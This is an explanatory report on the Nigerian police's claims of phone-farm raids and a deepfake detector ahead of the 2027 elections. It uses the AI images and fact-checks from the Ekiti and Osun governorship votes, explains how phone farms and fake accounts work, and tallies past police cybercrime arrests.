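# Nigerian police and AI deepfakes before the 2027 elections

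## What the police announced in November 2026

In November 2026 the Nigeria Police Force said it was raiding phone farms and using software to find deepfakes ahead of the early 2027 general elections. A phone farm is a collection of phones or SIM cards that a few people use to run large numbers of online accounts. A deepfake is an image, recording or video that someone has made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that it appears to show something that did not happen. The police said their software was 99% accurate.

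These claims reached the public through a single article, *Nigeria Police Target AI Fakes Before Vote* (Ncube, 2026), published on 12 November by the Rio Times, an English-language news site that mostly covers Latin America. Ncube wrote that the police "claim" the 99% figure and warned that "key gaps remain". Searches of news sites and the open web found no police press release, speech or wire story behind the article, so readers cannot check which officer spoke, where, or when. One guess is that the police made the claims in an interview or a small briefing that Nigerian newspapers did not attend.

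Ncube wrote, in the present tense, that the police "raid phone farms", which could describe a nationwide campaign, one or two operations, or a standing practice. No public police document gives the number of raids, the towns, the phones seized, the people arrested or the charges. The charges would be the most useful of these, because court papers set out an offence and the evidence for it, and would show whether the people running a farm had anything to do with an election or were running an ordinary fraud.

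The software's name and maker are also not public. Outsiders could buy and test it if it is a commercial product, but not if the police built it. The police have not said publicly what kind of media it works on, and a program that examines faces in video cannot check a voice note. They also have not said who ran the test behind the 99% figure, how many items it used, where the items came from or how many were genuine. Even the meaning of "99%" is unclear. Accuracy is the share of all items in a test set that a detector labels correctly, but many detectors also print a confidence score for a single item, such as "99% AI-generated", and the two are easy to confuse.

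### The elections

Nigerians are due to elect the president and the National Assembly on 16 January 2027, and state governors and State Houses of Assembly on 6 February, according to Vanguard's *INEC, Police Warn Against Fake News* (2026), which the news site allAfrica republished. The police claims appeared about nine weeks before the presidential vote. A few states elect their governors on different dates. One of them, Ekiti in the south-west, voted in June 2026, after a campaign in which AI images circulated.

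Sources disagree on the date of the general elections, but the evidence for 16 January 2027 is stronger. Vanguard gave that date on 4 December in its report of a meeting where an official of the Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC) spoke. Financial Nigeria's *Nigeria faces its first 'deepfake election', new report warns*, about a study that draws on INEC data, gives the same date and adds that no presidential poll since 1999 has come so early in an election year. *Contested truths in the age of AI*, an article from the start of 2026 by the consultancy Africa Practice, gave 20 February 2027, which probably comes from an earlier timetable. Deutsche Welle's *Nigeria's Upcoming Election Marred by Rising AI Disinformation* (2026) put the vote "just over two months" away on 25 November, when 16 January was only 52 days off. That phrase would fit the governorship vote on 6 February,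 or it may be loose.

The incumbent, Bola Tinubu, is running on promises to fight insecurity and end the economic crisis. Deutsche Welle names Atiku Abubakar, a former vice president, and Peter Obi, a senior opposition figure, as his two main opponents. All three also ran in 2023, when Tinubu won.

The size of the electorate is also slightly uncertain. Leadership's *Verify Before You Publish* (2026) reported that Victor Ejechi, an analyst at the civic organisation BudgIT, spoke of about 103 million registered voters and 177,000 polling units. That is roughly 580 voters per unit. But a 6 October headline on Prompt News, which also published Oyeyemi's *INEC deploys AI to detect electoral fraud, deepfakes* (2026), put the register at 110 million. INEC has since announced the removal of invalid and duplicate entries, about 4 million in all by Vanguard's figures. Even if all of these entries were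 removed after the October count, they would explain only a little more than half of the difference.

Ejechi brought up the number of polling units to make a point about news. No newsroom can send a reporter to each of them, so on election day journalists depend on pictures, figures and messages from people they do not know. Voters are in the same position, and many of those messages travel by WhatsApp. Financial Nigeria's article summarises a study by Bloomwit Africa, a communications advisory firm, which found that 96.5% of Nigerian internet users are on WhatsApp. TikTok follows with 89.7%, then Facebook and Instagram with 89.2%. The firm counts 109 million internet users, which would make about 105 million people on WhatsApp. (Other estimates of the online population run much higher: Alor and Eweje (2026), in *Meeting of Nigerian Regulators on Information Integrity*, give more than 150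 million.)

These percentages count the people who use each app, not the amount of political news that passes through it, which nobody outside the closed groups can measure well. Bloomwit believes that much of the country's political conversation takes place in closed, encrypted groups, and that a damaging story has often circulated there for a day before it reaches the outlets that organisations watch. The firm advises organisations to strengthen their monitoring, so it has some interest in alarming them. But the police do face this problem, because an officer can run a detector only on a file he has, and a voice note in an encrypted group reaches him only if a member passes it on or the police seize a phone.

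Language also limits monitoring. Stories often break in Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo before they appear in English, according to Bloomwit. TechCabal's *Nigeria heads into 2027 election worried about AI, report warns it's unprepared* quotes a study that found that fact-checkers work mostly in English and INEC's monitoring is almost entirely in English, while AI tools that produce convincing content in Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Pidgin are now widely available.

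### Deepfakes and recycled media

Before the 2023 general election, deepfakes that falsely linked candidates to terror-related activities filled social media, according to Deutsche Welle. Some AI videos of politicians are simply comedy. Dubawa's *AI-generated disinformation looms ahead of Nigeria's 2027 elections* reproduces a frame from a slapstick clip in which police whisk President Tinubu away. The serious risk, according to the article, is a fabricated video of a candidate inciting violence, which could quickly lead to bloodshed. A working detector would flag both kinds of video as AI-generated, but it could not distinguish comedy from incitement.

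Much of what misleads voters involves no AI. Some of it is recycled media, which are genuine photos or videos shared with a false account of their place, date or purpose. In December 2026, Leadership reported, Oluseyi Olapoju, a digital investigation journalist at Agence France-Presse (AFP), told Nigerian reporters that people had reused photographs from the 2019 general elections in later years as pictures of new incidents in Ojo, a part of Lagos, and in Benin, the capital of Edo State.

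Even if the police software detected AI images perfectly, it would pass a recycled photograph as genuine, because the photograph did come from a camera. Finding an earlier copy exposes the reuse. Olapoju recommended Google Lens, which searches for matching images, and the Wayback Machine, which stores old versions of web pages.

Detectors also can't catch false figures, which can lead to serious accusations without any fake picture or recording. Ejechi told the same audience that in 2023 his own newsroom published election figures from another media organisation without checking where they came from. The figures were labelled with the wrong state, and a political party later used them at a press conference to accuse INEC of manipulating the election. The newsroom published a correction.

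### Who does what

INEC runs federal and state governorship elections, keeps the voter register and publishes results on its Result Viewing Portal, IReV. In May 2026 regulators, police and civic groups met in Lagos to prepare for the vote, and Alor and Eweje compiled the proceedings. Lawrence Bayode of INEC told the meeting that the commission planned a system to monitor election information in real time, a framework for responding to false stories and an AI-driven "Election Information Integrity Platform". He also conceded that public confidence in INEC had seriously eroded, which is a problem because the commission counters rumours mainly with its own statements. Premium Times' *INEC Sets Up AI Unit to Combat Election Misinformation* (2026) reported that the commission has since set up an AI division inside its technology department.

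The Nigeria Police Force National Cybercrime Centre (NPF-NCCC) is the police unit for online crime. It is separate from the National Cybersecurity Coordination Centre, also called NCCC, which is under the National Security Adviser and works with INEC on monitoring. Much of the police centre's known work concerns fraud. In February 2026 it arrested seven suspects in a cross-border case and recovered 26 phones, 42 SIM cards and a laptop, according to *UK, Meta assist Nigeria to burst cross border online fraud syndicate* (Ononye, 2026). Britain's National Crime Agency and Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, have worked with the centre against fraudsters.

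At the Lagos meeting, Egbunike Nnamdi Emmanuel spoke for the centre and described its election work. Its "cyber election desks" monitor the digital space, write regular reports and refer serious matters to the Inspector-General. Officers assess the evidence on each incident the desks find and decide whether it amounts to a crime. If it does, they can investigate; otherwise the matter may go to a regulator or another agency. Emmanuel stressed that the police do not regulate speech or political truth, and that they cannot arrest people for a false or offensive post unless it also involves something such as incitement, cyberstalking or a direct threat to public safety.

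Even if the software correctly labels a video as AI-made, the police still have to find out who made it and whether publishing it was a crime, so a detector resolves less of a case than the November claims might suggest. The summary of Emmanuel's talk, six months before the Rio Times article, has no mention of a deepfake detector or phone farms. The police may have acquired the software later, or he may have had no reason to bring it up.

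Requests to take material down often go through the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), which has run a situation room through three election cycles. Its staff use AI tools to search public posts but do not intercept encrypted messages. Ayodele Bakare of NITDA told the meeting that platforms can take hours or longer to act on a request. In the meantime, the agency relies on public warnings and fact-checkers, and on the security agencies where public order is at risk.

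The fact-checking organisation DUBAWA publishes verdicts on claims and monitors AI propaganda. Its assistant editor, Lois Ugbede, told Deutsche Welle that AI-driven disinformation was "becoming commonplace" and that parties were already using inflated crowds to suggest a large following. The Centre for Democracy and Development, a research and advocacy group, ran a social media "war room" during the 2023 election. mySociety's *Countering information disorder in Nigerian elections* describes how the centre's staff looked for false stories and the people spreading them. The public could also send in doubtful claims through a chatbot. The Nigerian Fact-checkers' Coalition brings several such organisations together.

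None of these groups can arrest anyone or remove a post, but they have made politicians retract claims. A fact-checker told the Reuters Institute that Peter Obi took back some of his facts and figures in 2023 after repeated checks. Tinubu corrected himself after a report debunked his claim that voter cards expire.

Vanguard reported that INEC's chairman, Joash Amupitan, has warned of fabricated audio messages that tell voters their polling unit has moved. INEC can correct such a message at once without a detector, because it knows where its polling units are. Fact-checkers can spread the correction, NITDA can ask a platform to remove the recording, and the police can look for the person who made it. A detector is more useful when there is no official record to check against, as with a recording of a politician's private conversation.

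### What the Inspector-General said afterwards

Olatunji Disu, who heads the national force as Inspector-General of Police, spoke about election misinformation at least twice in the three weeks after the Rio Times article.

On 24 November he gave a keynote address in Abuja at the Media and Development Conference of the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development (CJID), a Nigerian media organisation. According to ThisDay's *2027 Polls* (2026), a News Agency of Nigeria report, he called the information environment a new battlefield, where fake videos, manipulated audio and false stories could set off violence. He praised CJID and DUBAWA for their work on foreign manipulation, AI-generated disinformation and coordinated campaigns. Mohammed (2026) also reported this praise in *IGP commends CJID, DUBAWA for exposing emerging threats to electoral integrity*.

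Much of the speech was about trust in the police. Disu promised that the force would stay neutral and that officers who supported a party or candidate would face discipline. He also addressed the arrest and prosecution of journalists over alleged cybercrimes, saying that "journalism is not a crime" and that the police under his leadership would not be used against people with opposing political views. He returned to the subject on 2 December, setting out steps to deal with complaints of harassment and intimidation and to improve relations between reporters and officers, according to *IGP Disu outlines steps taken to protect press freedom in Nigeria* (Mohammed, 2026).

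The next day, in Lagos, Disu addressed a meeting that the police had organised with the Crime Reporters Association of Nigeria on misinformation before the elections. This time he focused on old footage. ThisDay's *IGP to Journalists* (2026) reports that he warned against old videos and pictures presented as current, statements falsely attributed to officials, and invented attacks on particular communities. Vanguard also lists doctored photographs, premature announcements of results and false reports of attacks on polling units. According to Leadership, he cited a video of a police officer accused of misconduct that resurfaced years after the force had disciplined the man, who had since died. Disu complained that such clips lead to needless investigations and take officers away from other work.

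The dead officer's video is recycled media. A deepfake detector would have passed it as genuine and saved the police no time at all.

In ThisDay's reports of the two speeches and Vanguard's report of the second, Disu does not mention phone farms, detection software or the 99% figure, nor does he withdraw the claims. Newspapers shorten speeches, so these omissions are weak evidence against the November announcement. But both audiences were journalists who had come to hear about false information, and a detector that is almost never wrong would have interested them. Leadership reported that in Lagos it was Olapoju of AFP who gave reporters a list of AI-detection tools to try, including SynthID, Hive AI and Deepware.

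## AI images in the Ekiti election of June 2026

Ekiti State elected a governor on 20 June 2026, almost seven months before the presidential vote, and fact-checkers found two AI images circulating on polling day. The day before the election, CJID (2026) reported that the state had 1,059,360 registered voters, of whom 1,028,929 had collected the cards they needed to vote. Governor Biodun Oyebanji of the All Progressives Congress (APC), President Tinubu's party, won a second term. He officially received 319,224 votes, nearly 85% of the valid ones, according to the Centre for Democracy and Development's statement *CDD-EAC Commends Peaceful Conduct of Ekiti Governorship Election* (CDD-West Africa, 2026). Oluwole Oluyede of the Peoples Democratic Party (PDP) came second with 40,543. Oluyede's campaign and the third-placed candidate rejected the result.

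The winning margin was almost 280,000 votes, so a fake picture is very unlikely to have changed who won. The two images are still useful because the police say their software can judge this kind of material, and because the fact-checkers published the steps they took.

### The queue of vote sellers

The first image appeared on X and showed a dense crowd in an orderly queue, which the caption described as "Ekiti people waiting to sell their votes". CDD Fact Check, the centre's fact-checking site, rated the claim false in *AI-generated image claiming “Ekiti people waiting to sell their votes”* (2026).

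The checkers first noted that the people in the image looked too alike, with indistinct and repeated faces, that their arrangement was too smooth, and that the depth and perspective were inconsistent. They then looked for the usual features of a polling unit, such as INEC officials, ballot boxes, accreditation materials and signs, and saw none. They also found no credible report from observers, INEC or the press that people had queued to sell votes. They do not mention using an AI detector or searching for earlier copies of the image.

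Their verdict is probably right, but some of their reasons are weak. Faces in real crowd photographs also look blurry and alike after a phone and then a messaging app have compressed the image. The missing ballot boxes would be a reason to doubt a picture of a polling unit, but the caption mentioned only people waiting to sell their votes, and buyers in Ekiti often paid voters elsewhere. The faulty perspective is better evidence, although the article describes it only in general terms.

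Vote buying did take place. CDD-West Africa's *CDD-EAC Preliminary Statement On the 2026 Ekiti State Off-Cycle Governorship Election* (2026) lists incidents by polling unit. Observers reported that voters at one unit in the Gbonyin area went to a nearby room after casting their ballots and received about ₦10,000 each. At another, in Ode-Ekiti, voters indirectly confirmed their choice to party operatives, who signalled to accomplices to pay them. *Party agents use numbered slips instead of cash for vote buying* (Ogunrinde, 2026) reported that agents asked voters to show their marked ballot papers as proof. ThisDay's *In Landslide, Oyebanji Wins Second Term As INEC Declares Ekiti Election Results* (2026) reported that a separate observer group, with 598 people in the field, recorded 24 electoral offences in nine of the state's 16 local government areas and was mainly concerned about vote buying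 and intimidation.

The fake image's message was partly true. Some people in Ekiti did sell their votes, but the buyers used side rooms, slips and signals, and no observer described a long public queue. Anyone who believed the image would have misunderstood how the vote buying worked, and perhaps how many people took part.

This makes the image awkward to debunk. CDD Fact Check added that vote buying "remains a known concern", so that readers would not take its verdict as a denial of the practice. If the police published only a detector's label, a party agent could present it as proof that the stories of vote buying were invented. Such denials were already circulating on polling day, when an X user claimed that the APC had no part in buying votes. The Nigerian Fact-checkers' Coalition rated the claim incorrect, citing a video in which a resident confirmed that votes were for sale and a newspaper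 report of a violent clash between party supporters over vote buying.

### The turnout in Ado-Ekiti

A Facebook user shared the second image as evidence of a massive turnout in Ado-Ekiti, the state capital. In the Nigerian Fact-checkers' Coalition's *LIVE-CHECK* (2026), Lademi Aborisade reports seeing features typical of AI images, without listing them. Two online detectors, AI or Not and DeepAI, then returned scores of 99% and 97% "AI-generated". A reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online, found no source. The coalition's verdict was "incorrect".

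The two figures are confidence scores for this one image, not measures of the tools' accuracy. The reverse image search adds little. A match from an earlier year would have proved that the picture was old, but a checker would expect to find no match for either an AI image or a genuine photograph taken that morning.

The best evidence about turnout came from people at the polling units. CJID (2026), in a mid-day statement, gave counts for three units in the Ado local government area:

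| Polling unit | Time | Voted | Registered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 02, Ward 08 | 12:46 p.m. | 86 | 472 | 18% |
| Mary Mount Primary School | 1:28 p.m. | 172 | 784 | 22% |
| Unit 09, Ward 07 | 1:41 p.m. | 132 | 689 | 19% |

By the afternoon, queues at many units across the state had shrunk or gone, and officials in several places said most people who intended to vote had already done so. Three units are too few to describe a city, but the statewide figures also suggest low turnout. INEC counted 382,010 votes, about 36% of the register. TVC News (2026) reported that Yiaga Africa, an election observer group, had estimated turnout at between 34.0% and 38.1% from a sample of about 250 polling units.

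The fake picture matched what some officials had been telling reporters about turnout. Abayomi Shogunle, the police commissioner in charge of the election, said that morning that there was "a high turnout of voters", according to BusinessDay's *As Police Commissioner denies officers’ involvement in electoral malpractice, vote buying* (2026). Oyebanji also praised a large turnout after he had voted. Both men spoke early and may have been describing the places they had seen or heard from, and nothing connects either of them to the image. But the police would find it awkward to rule on a fake that supported their own commissioner's claim. A detector would not settle the argument about turnout either, since a genuine photograph of one busy polling unit would pass and could still mislead people about the rest of the state.

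Neither image can be firmly linked to the press coverage of AI in November. The nearest link is Lois Ugbede's remark to Deutsche Welle about parties that use inflated crowds to suggest a large following. The Ado-Ekiti picture fits that description better than the queue of vote sellers. Ugbede had edited some of the coalition's checks before the Ekiti vote, so she may well have known about the picture. But her remark was general, and voters in a crowd are not necessarily party supporters.

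### Counting the claims

A third AI image, which had circulated before polling day, falsely suggested that the journalists' union had endorsed a candidate, according to CJID's statement of 19 June. The union's denial settled the matter, because the union knows whom it has endorsed, and would have done so even if the image had been made without AI.

Most of the claims that fact-checkers examined in Ekiti did not involve AI. RoundCheck (2026) listed nine checks by the coalition, one of which concerned an AI image. CDD Fact Check listed five Ekiti items, one of which also concerned an AI image. Two subjects appear on both lists, so together they cover 12 different claims.

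| Type of claim | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| AI image | 2 | Queue of vote sellers; turnout in Ado-Ekiti |
| Old or misplaced picture | 3 | Food handout; sachets of gin; court headline |
| Real unrest, wrongly linked to the election | 1 | Violence in Isan-Ekiti |
| Statement in words | 4 | Two reports of support for the governor; number of parties in the race; denial of vote buying |
| Other claims about APC handouts | 2 | Voter cards for people from outside the state (a video); bread |

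AI images account for two of the 12 claims. Adding the union image and a false endorsement that another group checked makes it three of 14, or about one in five. The coalition rated two of the 14 claims correct and another partly correct.

These numbers cover only what fact-checkers chose to examine, so AI material could have made up a larger or smaller share of what voters saw. CJID's team said at mid-day that it had verified only one claim, because most were too vague to check. For example, people were saying that voter-accreditation machines had failed, but did not say where.

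The recycled pictures were fairly easy to deal with. On 19 June a claim spread on Facebook that Ekiti residents were collecting food from politicians, with an image of people holding an APC placard and packs of Semovita, a semolina product. CDD Fact Check's *Voters show off food items ahead of the governorship election* (2026) traced the image to a video online since 9 June. The video showed APC supporters in Oyo, another south-western state, at an event for a man who hoped to become its governor. The centre rated the claim "false" and the coalition rated it "misleading", although both had found the same thing.

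An X user posted photographs of branded gin sachets and said they were being used to buy votes in Ekiti. Ogungbure found in *Photos of sachet gin used for APC’s campaign, unrelated to election* (2026) that the sachets also came from Oyo, where a candidate had used them as campaign material in a 2025 by-election in Ibadan North. The third item was a screenshot, spread on WhatsApp, of a 2019 newspaper headline about an Ekiti court and the Supreme Court. The original story was about the location of a local government's headquarters. An ordinary Google search was enough to find it, according to ICIR's *Pre-election LIVE-CHECK for Ekiti 2026 governorship election* (2026).

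The pictures of food and gin were genuine, but like the fake queue, they were false evidence of something that does happen, since parties in the region hand out gifts.

Candidates' withdrawals caused a different sort of confusion. On 18 June a Facebook account in the name of Opeyemi David Falegan, the Accord party's candidate, published a supposed press statement saying that the PDP's Oluyede now supported him. NDR's *Ekiti PDP Governorship Candidate, Oluyede, Did Not Endorse Accord Candidate, Falegan* found no official record or credible evidence of this. On the same day the Zenith Labour Party's candidate did step down in favour of the governor, without his party's consent. The Social Democratic Party's state branch also declared for the governor, while its candidate and national leaders insisted that he was still running. These events gave voters who had heard about them some reason to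 believe the false claim about Oluyede.

False claims that a candidate has withdrawn predate the current image generators. Days before the 2022 Ekiti election, an X user circulated a two-page document falsely stating that the candidate Segun Oni had withdrawn, according to NDR's *How Algorithms Spread False Claims of Candidate Withdrawals and Endorsements* (2026). A chatbot could now write such a document in seconds, but checking it still means asking the candidate.

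The coalition relied heavily on the police account in the Isan-Ekiti case. An X user shared a video and claimed that unrest had broken out in the town after someone shot a man dead ahead of the vote. Shogunle confirmed the unrest and blamed it on a football match. CJID's observers confirmed that people had burned down the police station, two tipper trucks and a bus that had brought officers from Abuja. Citing "police and other sources", the coalition accepted that the violence was unrelated to the election and rated the claim partly correct. CJID's own check also traced the violence to a quarrel over football.

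The police made one of the day's errors themselves when they posted an election emergency number on X at 8:25 a.m. The number had 12 digits, and when CJID's staff called it three times between about 10:50 a.m. and 12:11 p.m., they heard a recording that it did not exist. They removed a zero and got through at 12:40 p.m. The man who answered said callers could simply do the same. The police account kept posting the 12-digit number.

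### How far the fakes spread

Neither fact-check gives views, likes or shares for its AI image. CDD Fact Check calls the image of a queue of vote sellers "viral" without giving a number. The centre's statement of 24 June lists viral claims its team had investigated, including those about the voter cards, the food and the violence in Isan-Ekiti, but doesn't mention the image. It also says that well-known people with large followings had shared some of the most viral claims. The image's absence from the list suggests that it was not among the biggest stories of the election, though the evidence is weak.

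Engagement figures exist for a few of the other items. The false PDP endorsement drew more than 272 likes within hours, according to NDR. An X post with the Semovita picture had more than 684,000 engagements, but that post was about the original event in Oyo. It is not known how many people saw the picture with the Ekiti caption.

A fake video about Benin City, in Edo State, has a much larger recorded audience. *How AI-Generated Video Was Used To Fake Bandit Attacks In Benin* (Lateef, 2026) reports that it had been on Facebook since 4 June 2026 and had drawn more than two million views, 53,000 likes and 24,000 shares. The narrator called on the Edo government to act, saying that bandits, as Nigerians call armed gangs that raid and kidnap, had entered the city and surrounded the state. A man presented as a bandit dared the federal government to come to Benin and threatened to kill anyone who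 tried to stop his group. Other footage showed armed men beside armoured vehicles.

DUBAWA's investigators extracted still frames with the tool InVID and searched for matching images. They found that the police in Ekiti had already debunked the same video, which people there had used to support false claims of attacks on universities and other colleges. Lateef reports a 95.6% probability that the video was AI-generated, using the detectors Hive and Deepware, but does not make clear which one produced the figure. The investigators also tried error level analysis, which re-saves an image and compares how much each part changes, because edited areas sometimes change differently. They found inconsistent patches, but these are weak evidence that a clip from Facebook is fake, since each upload compresses the file again.

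The footage of the armed men and their vehicles was real. DUBAWA traced it to a June 2025 report about a peace meeting between security personnel and armed groups in Katsina State, more than 700 kilometres away. The video was partly a deepfake and partly recycled media, and a single score for the whole file would not show which part was which. If an officer tested only the section with the vehicles, a good detector would correctly find no AI in it.

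The Ekiti connection also suggests that police could use a cheaper tool than a detector: software that matches copies of a known fake. Once one police command has established that a clip is fake, other commands need only recognise it when it reappears with a new story. Matching software is simpler and more reliable than a detector, although heavy editing can defeat it. Lateef does not say how long before DUBAWA's check the Ekiti police made their finding, so it is unclear whether a shared record would have reached officers in Edo in time to limit the panic.

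### Osun in August

Osun State, which borders Ekiti, held its own governorship election in August 2026. CDD Fact Check lists six items about it. Three are about whether videos show what people said they did: a shooting in Ilesa East, Governor Adeleke's reaction to the declaration of victory, and the arrival of Edo's governor with supporters who made inciting remarks. Another is about whether the APC lost at a former governor's polling unit, and a fifth covers five false claims. The sixth is about whether the police invaded a centre in Modakeke and used tear gas to disrupt the distribution of election materials. Because the police were the accused in that case, voters would have had good reason to want an answer from someone else.

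None of the six Osun headlines mentions AI, whereas the centre put "AI-generated" in the headline of its Ekiti check. That fits the pattern in Ekiti, where most of the checks concerned ordinary falsehoods. But a headline can't establish how a video was made, so the Osun checks don't provide a count comparable to Ekiti's two in 12.

In Osun, the APC accused supporters of Accord of circulating AI-generated governorship results, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Election Results Cause Misinformation in Osun State* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The title presents the use of AI as fact, but the summary attributes the claim to the APC, which had an obvious interest in blaming a rival. The accusation led to calls for the police to intervene. Whether the numbers were right mattered more to voters than whether AI had produced them, and voters could check the figures against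 the polling-unit results on INEC's portal.

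## Phone farms and what raids on them can achieve

The fact-checkers in Ekiti did not establish how far the two AI images had spread, or whether anyone had paid to spread them. Raids on phone farms address one part of the problem, paid spreading. One person can make a fake picture on one phone, but making it look popular takes hundreds of accounts that like it, share it and argue about it. A phone farm can provide those accounts.

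### How a phone farm works

Most large platforms text a code to the phone number of anyone who opens an account, to check that a real person is behind it. Someone who wants a thousand accounts on one platform therefore needs roughly a thousand numbers.

Some farms only sell the use of phone numbers. They keep their cards in SIM boxes, which connect many SIM cards to the mobile network without a handset for each. When a customer opens an account, the farm receives the verification code and passes it on. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, describes an index that tracks this trade across more than 500 sites and apps. One card can be used to verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, so sellers recover its cost on popular apps such as Facebook and make their profit on the rest.

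Other farms run the accounts too. Software on a few computers makes racks of phones, each signed in to one or more accounts, post, comment and react. A hacker exposed one such farm at Doublespeed, an American startup backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to 404 Media's *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers*, the hacker could take control of more than 1,000 smartphones, which ran at least hundreds of accounts. Futurism's *Phone Phreaks* adds that he could see which computer managed each phone and which TikTok accounts it had. The company uses AI to invent the account holders, generate their videos and write comments, according to 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm*. The accounts advertised products, often without disclosing this, but the same equipment could promote a candidate.

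Customers usually pay by the job. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, bought standard packages, such as 100 comments or 1,000 views, for harmless posts they had written themselves. They did this in late 2025 for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga. They received 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views from 30,011 accounts for €252, or about four reactions per euro cent. Some of those accounts may have run on ordinary servers instead of phones, and a buyer can't easily tell which.

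According to the same study, such commercial accounts mostly promote cryptocurrency scams and advertising, although the political share has grown each year.

### Why platforms miss the accounts

If one server runs a thousand accounts, they all connect from a few internet addresses, often in a data centre that few ordinary Facebook users connect from, so a platform can block them together. Phones in a farm connect through the mobile network, where companies share each address among many customers, so blocking an address would also cut off genuine users.

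Dave Chronister, who runs the security company Parameter Security, told The Cipher Brief that phone farm operators constantly swap SIM cards and device identifiers so that the activity does not appear to come from one source.

Fake accounts are much easier to verify with physical SIM cards than with virtual numbers. Virtual numbers, which companies buy in bulk over the internet, carry data that identifies the supplier, and many platforms refuse them. A physical SIM card from an ordinary network looks much like any other customer's. When the University of Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded only 21% of the time with one large supplier but more than 90% with another. They attribute much of the gap to the difference between virtual numbers and physical SIM cards.

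Platforms can still look for accounts that act together, for example by commenting on the same posts within minutes of each other. Five weeks after each purchase, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues checked the accounts that had served them and found that X had removed 82%, Facebook 39%, Instagram 22% and TikTok 4%. The average over the seven platforms they tested was 50.4%, up from about 13% in 2024. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which most Nigerian internet users are on, were all below that average.

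At those rates, most fake TikTok accounts that began operating in early December 2026 would still be active about five weeks later, at the presidential vote on 16 January 2027.

### How police find a farm

The most useful lead is probably a referral from a platform, because a platform can see that many accounts share devices, contact details or habits, which the police cannot see from outside. In the Agbor case, described below, Meta supplied signals that helped investigators identify the site.

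Police can also try to trace phone farms through SIM registration records. Nigerian mobile companies must register each card to a named person and link it to a national identity number, so a few people with hundreds of cards should stand out. But Commsrisk, a trade site about telecoms fraud, describes criminals who pay other people to obtain cards, and others who get them through phone company staff. The register then contains real names, but they lead police to people who have never seen the farm.

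Traffic patterns can help locate a phone farm. Forensic Focus' *Unmasking SIM Farm Scam Centers With Location Intelligence* lists several signs, including large numbers of SIM cards that never move and cards that rapidly connect to and disconnect from the network. The article promotes a product of SS8, which sells location tracking to police, so it is not a neutral guide to how well the method works. Stationary phones can also be a misleading sign, since a crowded block of flats contains many that stay put all night.

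This equipment has innocent uses. Chen and Walker (2025) explain in *How a SIM farm like the one found near the UN threatens telecom networks* that SIM farms began with legitimate uses before fraudsters adopted them for scam calls and texts. A campaign office with forty volunteers and forty phones might look suspicious in the records, and raiding it in the weeks before an election would be sensitive.

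The search methods carry a risk in Nigeria, because an officer who can locate a rack of SIM cards from network data can locate a protest organiser in much the same way. ICIR's *Surveillance by proxy* reports a growing number of cases in which the security agencies used phone records to find people, including activists. One man, Sanyaolu, spent two days in detention around a protest on 12 June and said that agents had blindfolded and handcuffed him.

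### What Nigerian police have raided

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a phone farm in Nigeria that worked for a party or a politician, and Ncube names none. Almost all the operations that police have described in more detail involved fraud.

The closest match to a phone farm was the cross-border case in which police arrested seven men and recovered 26 phones. The raid took place on 13 January 2026 in Agbor, a town in Delta State in southern Nigeria, and the National Crime Agency announced it on 20 February. The men allegedly posed as cryptocurrency traders and posted false reviews to persuade British and American investors to send them money. They may have used hundreds of fake Facebook accounts. The agency also said the centre was allegedly recruiting young people and training them for future frauds.

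A few dozen phones may be enough to run hundreds of accounts. A political operation of that size would fit in one room, and the neighbours might not notice it.

In July the Nigeria Police Force listed 21 suspects from recent work by its cybercrime centre, the NPF-NCCC. The largest case concerned staff logins at the phone company MTN, which suspects allegedly used to credit airtime and turn it into data for more than 2,000 prepaid lines, at a cost of about ₦7.7 billion. Vanguard gives separate numbers for the other cases:

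- six people in Asaba, accused of impersonating famous people to defraud foreigners
- four linked to a Telegram network that sold stolen personal data, mainly of people in Britain
- three over a fake investment site
- one over a video with audio falsely attributed to President Tinubu
- one over a Facebook post which claimed that nearly 1,000 Boko Haram members had gone to Abuja

These add up to 15, which leaves six for the MTN case. In January, SaharaReporters' *Nigeria Police Arrest Six In N7.7Billion Telecom Cyberfraud, Recover Houses, Phones, Laptops* (2026) had already reported six arrests in that case. The July list therefore summarised several months' work rather than 21 new arrests. Only the last two suspects' cases involved political or security rumours, and the police accused each of them over a single item, not of running a network of accounts.

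In October, police arrested one man who had almost as many phones as the whole Agbor group (Abdulrasheed, 2026, *Police arrest man for alleged online fraud, recover 25 phones, many ATM and SIM cards*). Later that month, the cybercrime centre announced eight arrests over investment fraud, romance scams and money laundering that had cost victims abroad more than $2 million. Four of the eight were in Agbor and nearby Okpanam, and the lead again came from Britain's National Crime Agency (Oduah, 2026, *Police bust money laundering networks involved in $2m fraud, arrest 8*). Police said the suspects used invented identities on social media and messaging apps, and that one ran Facebook accounts under several names.

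| Announced | Arrests | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 6 | Theft of airtime and data from MTN |
| February 2026 | 7 | Investment fraud, from Agbor |
| July 2026 (without the MTN case) | 15 | Fraud or stolen data (13); false audio of the president (1); false Boko Haram post (1) |
| Early October 2026 | 1 | Online fraud |
| Late October 2026 | 8 | Investment fraud, romance scams and money laundering |

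That makes 37 arrests, 35 of them over fraud or stolen data. In one larger raid, in November 2024, police arrested 113 foreigners and 17 Nigerians in the Jahi district of Abuja, according to Peoples Gazette's *Police arrest 130 Nigerian, Chinese, Malaysian nationals for alleged cybercrime* (2024).

The February and July announcements report arrests, not charges or convictions, and in July the police said the suspects were presumed innocent. If the police count cases like these as raids on phone farms, their November claim could be true and still have little to do with the election.

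The Agbor cases also give some idea of how long a raid's effect lasts. Nine months after the January arrests, police returned to the town over the same kind of fraud. Nothing public connects the two groups, so the first raid may well have shut down the first group, but it did not stop others from doing the same work nearby.

### The Latvian network

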